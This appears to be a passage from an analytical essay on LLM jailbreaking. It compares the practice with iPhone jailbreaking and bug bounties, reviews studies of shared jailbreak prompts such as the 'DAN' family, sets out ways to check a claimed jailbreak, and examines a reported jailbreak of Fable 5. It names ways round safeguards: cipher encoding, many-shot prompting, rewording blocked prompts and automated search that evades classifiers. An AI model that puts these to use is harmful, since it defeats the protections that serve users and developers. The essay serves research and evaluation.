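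Many of the people who tell this story benefited from it, so they have reason to remember a publicity campaign as a public service. Some hackers refused to take part. In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman describe the "anti-security" movement of the early 2000s, many of whose members thought that only underground hackers should know about exploits. Some encouraged others to hack security professionals. Hackers like these leave few public records, so histories based on what hackers published tend to understate how common secrecy was.

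The essay also points out that security experts had spent their careers on technical flaws and were poorly prepared for harm that didn't depend on them. It opens with a 2019 speech by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, who said that most of the harm people suffer from technology comes from "abuse", by which he meant using a product exactly as it works to hurt someone. For example, a man who harasses a former partner through an ordinary messaging app doesn't need to break into anything.

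Jailbreaking could easily leave the same gap. If a model gives a harmful answer the first time someone asks, there is no refusal to overcome and nothing clever to post. People who enjoy beating safeguards are therefore likely to overlook places where a safeguard is missing.

### What keeps volunteers working

The ethnographies describe hackers who love what they do, but don't measure whether that makes them work longer. Lakhani and Wolf tried to measure this in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*. In October 2001 and April 2002, they emailed developers listed on SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source software. About a third of the people they contacted gave usable answers, for a total of 684 people on 287 projects.

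Each developer could choose up to three reasons for contributing. About 59% said they needed the software themselves, 45% found the code intellectually stimulating to write, and 41% wanted to become better programmers. Only 11% chose reputation among other open-source developers. Reputation may matter more to people who attack software than to people who write it, or developers may not like to admit they care about it.

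Lakhani and Wolf then examined which answers were associated with longer hours on a project. Feeling creative had the largest effect, nearly twice that of being paid and nearly three times that of wanting a reputation. They found no sign that payment weakened the effect of creativity, although laboratory experiments had suggested that rewards can reduce interest in a task.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The factors in the model explained only 18% of the variation in effort. The researchers also used the logarithm of weekly hours, but a quarter of respondents had spent no time on the project that week. Zero has no logarithm, so they replaced it with 0.00005 hours. With natural logarithms, the gap between no work and one hour is then 9.9 units, while the gap between one hour and 40 hours is only 3.7. The analysis therefore mostly separates people who did some work that week from those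 who did none. It also can't rule out that working hard on a project makes people feel more creative.

The finding about payment is even harder to apply to jailbreaking. Lakhani and Wolf counted about 40% of developers as paid, but only 13% had received money directly for their contributions. The other paid developers worked on open-source projects during their day jobs, with their supervisors' knowledge. Unlike a salary, which pays for time, a bounty pays only for a result that fits its rules. People may enjoy the work just as much, but a bounty gives them much more reason to change what they look for.

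The most common motive, needing the software, also has a different effect in jailbreaking. A developer who needs a feature benefits from publishing the code, because others will check it and may improve it, whereas someone who relies on a jailbreak has reason to keep it secret.

### What happened to iPhone jailbreaking

Jailbreaking an iPhone means disabling the check that stops the phone from running software Apple hasn't approved. Motherboard's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, written ten years after the first iPhone, collects accounts from people who did it.

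Among early iPhone hackers, the first person to find a new way in got the credit. In 2007, David Wang was a college student who couldn't afford an iPhone and hoped to make internet calls on the cheaper iPod Touch. Other hackers had already broken into the iPhone using a Mac, so he worked out how to do it on Windows and posted 74-step instructions. By October 2007, visiting a website called JailbreakMe was enough to jailbreak a device, and pranksters tried it on display phones in Apple Stores.

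Jay Freeman built Cydia, a store for unapproved apps, and said in 2011 that the point was "to fight against the corporate overlord". Cydia had 4.5 million weekly users that year. It took in $250,000 a year, most of which went back into supporting the apps and their developers. Wang's group, the iPhone Dev Team, relied on donations and outside jobs.

Prices for the same kinds of flaws then rose far beyond what a donation page could bring in. In September 2015 Zerodium, a company that buys exploits and says it sells them only to government organisations, offered $1 million for a way to remotely take over devices running iOS 9. Fortune (2015) called it the largest prize on record for such an exploit. TechYes' *The rising cost of cracking the iPhone* reports an offer of $1.5 million for iOS 10 a year later. By 2019 the figure was $2 million, according to *WEN ETA JB* (Benoist-Vanderbeken and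 Perigaud, 2019).

In December 2016 Luca Todesco, then 19, jailbroke a Motherboard reporter's new iPhone 7 in his bedroom but had no plans to publish the method. Motherboard attributes this to the method's possible value, up to $1 million, but doesn't quote Todesco giving that reason. Another reason to keep quiet was that Apple could have fixed any bugs he published. He already had most of the bugs he needed for the iPhone 7 from earlier versions, so he first broke into one within hours of getting it.

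Money was only part of the reason public jailbreaks became scarce. A former Apple employee described many early hackers as young people with plenty of free time who eventually needed a job, and some went to work for security companies or Apple. Apple also added many of the features that people had jailbroken their phones to get. Freeman told Motherboard that this led to a "death spiral", in which fewer users attracted fewer developers, who made fewer things worth jailbreaking for.

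Jailbreaking had also become much harder. One early method relied on a bug in how the phone opened an image file. By 2017 a full jailbreak required a chain of several bugs, each hard to find. Benoist-Vanderbeken and Perigaud wrote in 2019 that a complete chain, starting in the web browser and surviving a restart, now took too long to develop. Public jailbreaks were usually simple apps that covered only part of the chain. The security company iVerify says the defences Apple has introduced since 2018 have hindered attackers too, although current attacks can get past many of them. Some people therefore still find these flaws, but they don't share them with hobbyists.

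Public releases continued even when prices peaked, which suggests that money alone doesn't explain their decline. In September 2019, the year of the $2 million offer, somebody published checkm8, an exploit for code that runs when an iPhone starts up. Trail of Bits, in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), expected hobbyists to build a jailbreak on it soon. But checkm8 needs physical access to the phone and has to run again after every restart, as Schneier points out in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*. It wouldn't have qualified for a prize that required a remote attack.

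Price probably does more to explain why complete, remote exploits vanished from public view than why so few people were left to publish the others. Jobs, falling demand and stronger defences seem to account for more of that second change. These causes are hard to separate, because defences that make exploits scarce also make them more expensive. Prices can likewise fall when exploits are plentiful. When Zerodium had a surplus of some iPhone exploits, its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, told SecurityWeek that public jailbreaks had probably helped researchers find bugs faster. Private sales are secret, so nobody can say what share of the decline was due to money.

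Public jailbreaks later stopped appearing for new iOS versions. As iOS 26 approached, iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon* reported that there was still no public jailbreak for any version newer than iOS 16.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Jailbreaking a model usually takes much less training than earlier hacking did. The developers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey had been programming for almost 12 years on average. George Hotz, who unlocked the first iPhone from its carrier in 2007, spent 500 hours on it and had to solder a wire to a chip. Most of the unpaid jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed spent an afternoon or less on an attack. Nobody will pay a million dollars for a jailbreak that thousands of people could find in an afternoon, so high prices are unlikely to stop people from posting easy ones.

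iPhone jailbreaking is a better guide to the hardest model jailbreaks, such as a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which would have to get past the classifiers as well as the model. A complete attack may need several parts that work together, as it did on the iPhone. If complete attacks continue to need this, amateurs will probably keep publishing narrow or partial jailbreaks, while more of the complete ones go to employers, buyers or private groups. People with Pliny's views may still publish everything.

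Jailbreakers also have a wider audience than earlier hackers did. Coleman warns that much hacker humour is too technical for outsiders to find funny, whereas anyone can enjoy a chatbot saying something it shouldn't. Credit should still influence what jailbreakers look for, but a large audience will reward the output more than the method, so an ingenious attack that produces a dull answer may impress only other specialists.

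A large audience is also worse at checking claims. Early iPhone hackers posted videos as proof, such as one of a phone playing an unauthorised ringtone, and usually followed them with instructions that anyone with the same phone and software could try. A screenshot of a chatbot may be fake or show a one-off answer, and a reader who tries the same prompt and gets a refusal can't tell which. Seeking status therefore produces less reliable evidence about models than it did about phones.

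Finally, jailbreaks can go out of date quickly. Todesco's bugs stayed useful from one version of iOS to the next because Apple didn't know about them. An AI developer can often block a jailbreak within weeks of learning about it, as Anthropic did with the one reported for Fable 5. Rewording may revive a jailbreak, as Pliny says, but a buyer can't count on that.

This encourages people to post a jailbreak while it still works instead of saving it for later. It also makes a person who can keep finding jailbreaks more valuable than any single jailbreak. If so, money will draw skilled amateurs away mainly through jobs, as when Pangea hired Joey Melo, and less through enormous prizes for individual finds. What they look for, and whether anyone else hears about what they find, will then depend on their employers.

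iPhone jailbreaking declined partly because Apple added many of the features people had been jailbreaking for, a cause that has very little to do with skill, audience or how long a method lasts. An AI developer could do something similar by refusing fewer harmless requests, such as the gory scene that one of Grosse and Ebert's respondents wanted for a book. Fewer ordinary users would then try to get round refusals, but the developer would also lose reports of any serious weaknesses that those users might have found by accident.

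## Reading publicly shared jailbreaks as evidence

Every publicly shared jailbreak reflects its author's choices about what to attack, when to stop and whether to share the result. A collection of posts therefore shows a community's habits fairly directly, but learning about the models from it takes more work.

### The public jailbreaks of 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites. People had shared the prompts between December 2022 and December 2023, and about 9% of the prompts (1,405) were jailbreaks. The researchers identified these mostly by users' own tags. Three people then classified a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed with each other.

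The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 78.7% shared only one. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days and moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out.

Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs, which fits the short, casual sessions that hobbyists described to Inie and colleagues. But the figures from Shen and colleagues measure how often accounts shared jailbreaks, not how often people looked for them. Somebody who posted once may have used another name elsewhere, or found ten jailbreaks and shared only one.

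Where people shared jailbreaks also changed quickly. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites such as FlowGPT, where users upload prompts for others to run, supplied more than 75%. Anyone who watched only Reddit that autumn would have seen jailbreaking decline, even though much of it had just moved elsewhere. Similar moves may explain part of the decline that *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* measured on a single forum.

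### One idea in many copies

People copy and edit each other's jailbreaks, so Shen and colleagues also grouped the prompts into families by how similar their wording was. They calculated the Levenshtein distance between each pair, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. "Detective" and "defective", for example, are one substitution apart. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. Then they used the Louvain algorithm to search for groups with many more links inside them than chance would produce.

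This gave 131 families. About 91% had fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small family came from two accounts on two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger ones came from 24 accounts on seven sources and lasted 208 days, on average. The oldest large family was "DAN", short for "do anything now", which asks ChatGPT to play a character without rules. It first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later.

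The method detects copied wording, so it can miss an idea that someone has copied and reworded. For example, a bookshop customer might ask for the vicar's diary entry on the day of the verdict instead of using the newspaper trick. Both requests put the ending inside a fictional document, but they share so little text that the method would count them as two families. The number of separate ideas is therefore probably smaller than the number of families.

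When posts copy one another, a thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent attempts. By a standard statistical correction, n posts in families of m posts each carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent posts. Here ρ measures how alike the members of a family are in whether they work, from 0 (no more alike than posts from different families) to 1 (identical). For 1,000 posts in 20 families of 50, the result is about 22 independent posts if ρ is 0.9, and still only about 39 if ρ is 0.5.

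The copies do test one idea repeatedly. If 50 people tried the newspaper trick and all reported what happened, the bookshop would get a good estimate of how often that trick works, but it would learn nothing about the vicar's diary. In practice, people who fail rarely post, so the bookshop doesn't get even that estimate.

Widespread copying is also imperfect evidence that a jailbreak is effective. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread because they work, which is plausible, but a prompt can also spread because it is funny or easy to find. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, 51% of the attacking dialogues used impersonation or fictional scenarios, but a different family, which the researchers named data poisoning, had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. Popularity was a poor guide to effectiveness there, even though the participants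 had every reason to use what worked.

### What a count of posts shows about a model

FlowGPT required users to choose a target model when they uploaded a prompt. About 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% were for GPT-4. This difference doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was more than thirty times as easy to jailbreak.

A count of publicly shared jailbreaks can't show whether GPT-3.5 was weaker than GPT-4, because the count also depends on how many people had the chance to attack each model. GPT-3.5 was free in 2023, while GPT-4 mostly required a subscription, so far more people could attack GPT-3.5. When Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the largest families of jailbreaks, they found five that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models.

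A lack of posts about a weakness is just as easy to misread, because it is good evidence that the weakness doesn't exist only if the weakness is the kind people enjoy looking for. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a certain weakness. If people enjoy looking for that kind of weakness, there might be a 90% chance that somebody would have posted about it by now if it existed. Finding no posts, the developer can lower its estimate to about 9%. If the weakness is dull and the chance of a post is only 20%, the developer can lower its estimate only to about 44%.

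Posts are better at establishing that a weakness exists. One prompt that other people can reproduce is enough, however odd the community it came from. The weakness was discovered no later than the earliest public post, though somebody may have found it privately much earlier. Discord users asked each other to keep one of the large families of prompts off public sites, and it took 142 days to reach Reddit.

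### A smaller and newer collection

*PrompTrend* covers January to May 2025. Its software gathered 352 candidate jailbreaks from Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and security forums. The researchers could process 312 of them, and removing prompts that had nearly the same meaning as another left 198. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, including translations, encodings and emotional appeals, and sent every version to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

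Only 2.0% of the attempts produced clearly harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. In Shen and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, the average was 68.5%.

Models probably became harder to jailbreak between 2023 and 2025, but these two figures can't show by how much. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from families that had already spread widely, while *PrompTrend* included obscure ones. Its 2.0% is also an average over all the rewritten versions, not the share of the community's jailbreaks that worked. Many of the rewrites may have broken a prompt that worked. If a jailbreak succeeds on every model in only one version out of 71, its success rate is 1.4%, but an attacker would use that version.

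Two further problems make the overall success rate of 2.0% hard to interpret. First, the models neither refused nor clearly complied in 44.9% of attempts. If a stricter judge counted even a tenth of these as successes, the rate would rise to about 6.5%. Second, testing 198 prompts in 71 versions on nine models should take about 126,500 tests, but the paper reports 199,368 and attributes the difference to retries after technical failures. That total is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, so the tests seem to have included the near-duplicates after all, in which case popular ideas count several times.

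*PrompTrend* also gives each jailbreak a risk score from 0 to 100. None scored above 47, and *PrompTrend* takes this as a sign that truly severe threats are rare in community forums. The collection is weak evidence for that conclusion. The score weights harm, sophistication and popularity equally, so a dangerous jailbreak that few people had noticed would score low. People who find a severe jailbreak also have the most reason not to post it.

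Much stronger models have since replaced the 2025 models, so neither collection is good evidence of how easy today's models are to jailbreak. The collections are more useful for studying how jailbreaks spread.

### Checking a claimed jailbreak

People who report on jailbreaking forums or read them for a developer usually have to judge a single claim from a prompt, a screenshot and a model's name. Four checks separate most strong claims from weak ones.

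The first step is to repeat the attack. The tester should start each attempt in a new conversation, keep the wording and settings the same, and record the failures too. Twenty attempts are enough to tell a reliable jailbreak from a lucky answer, but not to rule out one that rarely works. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all twenty times. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

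If every attempt fails, the developer may have blocked only that wording, as perhaps happened with Pliny's GPT-4o prompt. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. When they reworded the most effective ones, changing 5% of the words raised the success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. A tester should therefore try a few rewordings before rejecting a claim, and note separately that the original has stopped working.

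The second check is to ask for the same thing without the jailbreak. Shen and colleagues did this for all their questions and found that GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of them. Jailbreaks raised the rate to 68.5%, so only 27.5 percentage points of it were due to them. Dolly, an open model with very little safety training, answered 85.7% without a jailbreak, so a screenshot of it giving a forbidden answer would show only that it had hardly any safeguards.

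Sometimes a jailbreak makes a model refuse a request it would otherwise fulfill. GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails for different groups of voters when asked directly. With one jailbreak attached, it refused because the prompt had cast it as a character whose sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

For a claim about dangerous abilities, the comparison should also include weaker models. An Amazon report led to export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. The report included code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce an equivalent, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it badly wanted the controls lifted. But anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat the comparison, which makes it more useful than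 a general assurance that the jailbreak was harmless.

The third check, which model answered, is no longer trivial because a product such as Fable 5 can pass a blocked request to an older model, in this case Opus 4.8. Anthropic says users are notified when this happens, but a screenshot can easily omit the notice. Automated tests can also miss the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators ran Fable on a test of long tasks, it switched to Opus 4.8 partway through some of them. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response. The evaluators reported tasks that Fable completed alone separately from those that also involved Opus.

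To identify the model, the tester needs the record that the developer's system attaches to every response in the conversation. Asking the chatbot for its name is unreliable, because models often get this wrong and a jailbreak may have told the chatbot to play somebody else.

### Whether the answer is correct and useful

The last check is the hardest because a model can stop refusing and still produce nothing of value. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) argue in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that researchers often count such cases as successes. Most jailbreak papers claim their methods are highly effective, often with success rates near 100%. Souly and colleagues attribute the overcounting to poor test questions and scoring, and built the StrongREJECT benchmark to replace them.

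StrongREJECT has an AI model grade each answer, following instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). The grader first decides whether the answer is an explicit refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. A vague paragraph about how locks work would score low on specificity, even though it would count as a success under a measure that only checks for refusals.

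The grader has to mention errors in its reasoning, but neither rating directly measures whether the answer is true, and in doubtful cases the instructions favour the higher score. A detailed and confident recipe that doesn't work could therefore score very highly. Human readers can also mistake such a recipe for a working one, because few people who see a screenshot about chemistry are chemists.

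Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, couldn't safely or reliably grade instructions for a bomb, so they used questions with known answers and made models treat those as forbidden. Their questions included 1,000 on biosecurity and 1,000 school maths problems. They told some models to refuse the subject and trained others to do so. They left Claude 3.5 Haiku unchanged and reworded the maths problems instead, so that one about apples became one about bombs. As a control, they also reworded the problems to involve odd but harmless subjects, such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could still solve in that form.

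They then attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak and measured how much accuracy was lost. The jailbreak tax is

tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions that the unrestricted model gets right, and J is the share that the jailbroken model gets right among those it doesn't refuse. Leaving out refusals matters, because otherwise an attack that often failed would look as if it made the model stupid.

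In the bookshop example, the newspaper trick got the chatbot to name a murderer for 30 of 100 novels. Suppose that only 12 of those 30 names are right, so J is 40%. With the rule against spoilers switched off, the chatbot names the right murderer 80% of the time, so B is 80% and the tax is 50%. A screenshot of any of the other 18 answers would look like a leaked ending, but the name in it would be wrong.

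The tax on accuracy varied enormously between attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy very little. Attacks in which a second model keeps rewriting the request reduced it far more, by up to 92% on maths, even though Nikolić and colleagues had told the second model to leave the question unchanged. An attack's success at getting an answer was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was any good.

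Current models may not lose as much performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's own models. Many came from the company's bug bounty and from government red teams, so they were closer to what skilled outsiders use. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance on five sets of science questions, while Opus 4.6, given as much time to reason as possible, lost 7.7%.

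Much of the difference came from ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in some kind of code, which stronger models decode easily but weak models fail to decode at all. Performance also fell more on questions that require several steps of reasoning than on those that mostly require recall. In an early trial with a longer task that the model had to carry out on its own, a subset of the jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%.

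Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. This is sensible for a company that wants to know what a determined attacker could get, but a hobbyist who pastes in a prompt once will probably get worse answers than these figures suggest. The strongest attack, which automatically searches for text that confuses the classifiers and leaves the question unchanged, got past them 92–100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and their results seem strong enough to justify that advice.

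A tester can use the same method to check a single claim, by applying the jailbreak to harmless questions of similar difficulty, ideally ones that need the same kind of reasoning, and counting how many the model gets right. This shows whether the jailbroken model is still able to produce a correct answer to the dangerous question, though it doesn't prove that the answer it gave is correct. Nobody has to follow the dangerous instructions to run the test.

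A correct answer may still be useless to an attacker who could have found it elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity accounts for this by measuring what an attacker gains over existing tools. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same answer today would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

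A developer shouldn't dismiss a jailbreak report just because the model's answer was wrong or useless. The safeguard still failed, and a stronger model with the same weakness might answer accurately. The quality of the answer mainly affects how urgent the repair is.

### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model was "liberated", and credited methods in which several AI agents worked together on the prompts. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly Fable's system prompt.

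The news spread before anyone could check it. By midday on 12 June, Europa Press had published *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026), with a headline stating as fact that someone had broken Fable's security in under 48 hours and extracted manuals for cyberattacks and chemical processes. SecurityWeek treated this as a claim and asked Anthropic about it. Anthropic's reply is the most informative part of the public record.

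The screenshots are of little help with the first check. They show answers that Pliny chose to publish, but not how many attempts it took to get them. SecurityWeek's article also doesn't mention anyone independently repeating the results.

On the second, Anthropic's reply partly supports both sides. If Fable would have given the same general information to anyone who asked politely, Pliny bypassed nothing. But Anthropic also described the method as coaxing the model to continue despite its refusals, and called this a well-known limitation of nearly all language models. So apparently Fable refused at some point and Pliny got past the refusal. That meets the definition of a jailbreak used here, though not Anthropic's stricter one.

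Anthropic's wording was less strict in its post of 30 June, which described the jailbreaks of Fable reported so far as "minor", its least serious category. The company didn't name Pliny. If Pliny's jailbreak was among them, Anthropic had stopped disputing within three weeks that there was a jailbreak and was now making the better argument that it didn't matter.

The most damaging part of Anthropic's reply concerns the third check. The company said that Fable hadn't produced some of the outputs. The switch to Opus 4.8 could well explain this, especially since explosives and hacking are the sort of subject that triggers it. SecurityWeek doesn't report which outputs Anthropic meant or which model wrote them, and because several agents were involved, another model could have supplied some of the text. If Opus 4.8 wrote them, Fable's classifiers had worked as intended by detecting the request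 and redirecting it. Pliny might then have jailbroken Opus, which would be a real finding about a different model.

Nobody has published an expert assessment of whether the answers were correct, apart from Anthropic's own judgement that they gave no meaningful help. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is reassuring only to the extent that the review could detect attacks the safeguards had missed, and SecurityWeek doesn't explain how the review was done.

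On this evidence, Pliny probably got Fable to answer some requests it would normally refuse, but probably didn't defeat the classifiers that guard its most dangerous abilities. Neither party is neutral, since Pliny's reputation depends on breaking each new model quickly and Anthropic had just advertised the strongest safeguards it had ever released. Anthropic has better evidence about which model answered because it holds the logs. Pliny could strengthen the claim by publishing complete conversations that show which model wrote each response. Anthropic could support its denial by identifying the outputs it says came from something else.

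## What software bug bounties show about paying for flaws

A developer that doesn't want to depend on whatever jailbreakers choose to post can offer to pay for reports. Software companies have done this since at least 1995, when Netscape, which made an early web browser, opened a bug bounty, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have since measured who finds the flaws, when they move on, and what happens when bounties increase.

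### What the money buys

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared about three years of bounties for Google's Chrome browser and Mozilla's Firefox. Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 rewards and Mozilla $570,000 in 190, according to Greenberg (2013), in *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*. Google got more than two and a half times as many rewarded reports for nearly the same money, with an average reward of about $1,160 compared with Mozilla's $3,000. The browsers had different designs and different flaws to find, so this doesn't show that lower rewards work better.

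Network Computing reported that rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. Finifter and colleagues estimated that one developer on a browser security team would cost about $500 a day. The bounty looks cheap by comparison, since a single developer would probably have found far fewer than 501 flaws in three years. The daily figures leave out the cost of having employees read the reports, including the useless ones. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) also point out that counting reports isn't enough to measure the benefit, because a company's own staff would have found some of the flaws anyway.

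### Paying only the first person to report a flaw

Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If two hunters find the same one independently, the second gets nothing, however long the search took. Sridhar and Ng (2021) add in *Hacking for good* that duplicate reports are more likely when a company is slow to fix flaws, since each flaw stays open for others to find.

Paying only the first person to report a flaw is sensible, because otherwise a hunter could tell ten friends about it and the company would have to pay eleven times. But the rule also discourages hunters from studying a flaw carefully before reporting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hunter finds a flaw worth $1,000 while nine others are looking, and that each of the nine has a 5% chance of reporting it each day. If the hunter spends another day testing how far the flaw reaches, the chance of losing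 the reward is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A bonus for a thorough report would have to be almost $600 to make the extra day worthwhile.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google does adjust its rewards for the quality of the report. Many hunters still find the race to report a flaw first frustrating. In a survey of 159 hunters by Akgul and colleagues, duplicates ranked fourth or fifth among 16 challenges, almost level with poor support from the platforms that run bounties. Some of the hunters they interviewed avoid easy or popular kinds of flaw for this reason, so the risk of duplicates can also push people towards flaws that fewer others are looking for.

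### Why hunters move to new programmes

Bug bounty hunters usually start with the techniques they know best. Once those stop producing results, they have to learn something new to find another flaw in the same product. Meanwhile, other hunters are reporting the easier flaws and the company is fixing them. When a new programme opens, hunters can use their familiar techniques again.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, turned this into a simple model. It takes a hunter's first flaw in a programme as given. Let Pₖ be the chance that the hunter goes on to find at least k more. Then

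Pₖ₊₁ = β × Pₖ, with P₀ = 1 and β less than 1

so Pₖ = βᵏ, and the chance of stopping after exactly k further flaws is βᵏ(1 − β). If the reward at that point is Rₖ, the expected payoff, seen from the start, is

Uₖ = Pₖ × Rₖ

Suppose that β is 0.5, the first flaw pays $400, and each later one pays 20% more than the one before.

| Further flaws (k) | Chance of getting this far | Reward for this flaw | Expected payoff |
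| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | $400 | $400 |
| 1 | 50% | $480 | $240 |
| 2 | 25% | $576 | $144 |
| 3 | 12.5% | $691 | $86 |

A hunter who has found one flaw in a programme can expect to earn $240 by looking for a second there, or $400 by looking for a first flaw in a similar new programme. To keep the hunter, the old programme would have to pay $800 for the second flaw. The model overstates the appeal of new programmes because it treats finding the first flaw as certain. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's bug bounties never find a valid bug.

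Maillart and colleagues compared the model with rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. Within one programme, a hunter's total reward grew as k^1.40, where k is now the number of flaws found, but the share of hunters who found that many fell as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives k^−0.45, so the expected payoff at the tenth flaw was about 35% of that at the first. When the researchers counted each hunter's finds across all programmes, the exponent was +0.19 and the payoff at the tenth flaw was about 55% higher than at the first, so hunters could expect to earn more by spreading their work across programmes.

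These figures are weaker evidence that an individual hunter runs out of flaws to find, because they compare different people. Someone who stops after one flaw may be less skilled or less interested than someone who finds ten. The curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted to the number of finds per hunter implies that the chance of finding another flaw rises from about 86% for people with around ten finds to 92% for people with around twenty. That rise would be surprising if all hunters were equally able and gradually running out of ideas.

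On average, weekly discoveries fell as t^−0.4 after a programme opened, which leaves about a fifth of the first week's rate after a year. Twitter's programme was an exception, with reports arriving at a nearly constant rate. *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) had already found falling numbers of reports at many organisations, using public data from HackerOne and Wooyun, a now-closed Chinese platform.

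It is less clear how many reports a new programme takes from existing ones. In the simplest regression by Maillart and colleagues, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect. They used HackerOne's own records from August 2014 to January 2020, which contained more than 50,000 valid reports. Their data included private programmes, which only invited hunters can join and which may lose fewer people to new programmes. Companies may also open programmes because existing ones are doing well. To try to account for this, Sridhar and Ng used the number of data breaches in the news over the previous nine months to predict how many programmes would open.

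Sridhar and Ng found that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age got 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large gap when the typical programme gets four. But Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, had reached the opposite conclusion on both age and new programmes, so these estimates seem to depend heavily on the method. Of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 12 preferred newer programmes and six preferred older ones, partly because the older programmes' staff had more experience with reports.

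### A few people find much of the total

Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that about 7% of hackers account for nearly 40% of valid reports. On average, a hacker in that group has submitted about nine times as many valid reports as one outside it. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, found a similarly large gap on another platform, Open Bug Bounty, and thought that knowledge and automated tools probably explained it. The accounts that Shen and colleagues studied shared jailbreaks just as unevenly.

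A company that hired only the top 7% of hunters would lose the other 60% of the reports, and perhaps some kinds of flaw altogether. *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015) describes Penn State research which found that a growing community of hunters reported a wider variety of flaws. In the HackerOne data that Maillart and colleagues used, a programme with twice as many hunters received slightly more than twice as many valid reports. They argue that each person brings a different mix of skills, so a newcomer can find what an expert has missed. But popular programmes may also have had more flaws to begin with, which would attract more hunters and produce the same pattern.

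### What a higher price changes

Elasticity is the percentage change in supply for each 1% change in price. Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for valid reports at the typical programme, so doubling the reward would bring 7% to 15% more of them. They conclude that hunters care mostly about things other than money. That conclusion is favourable to small companies and to HackerOne, where Ng worked.

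That conclusion goes too far, because their data didn't include how serious the flaws were. A higher reward might leave the number of reports about the same but make them much better. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, could test this because in July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for the most sensitive targets from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the reward for the least sensitive unchanged. Their data covered 957 bugs that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024.

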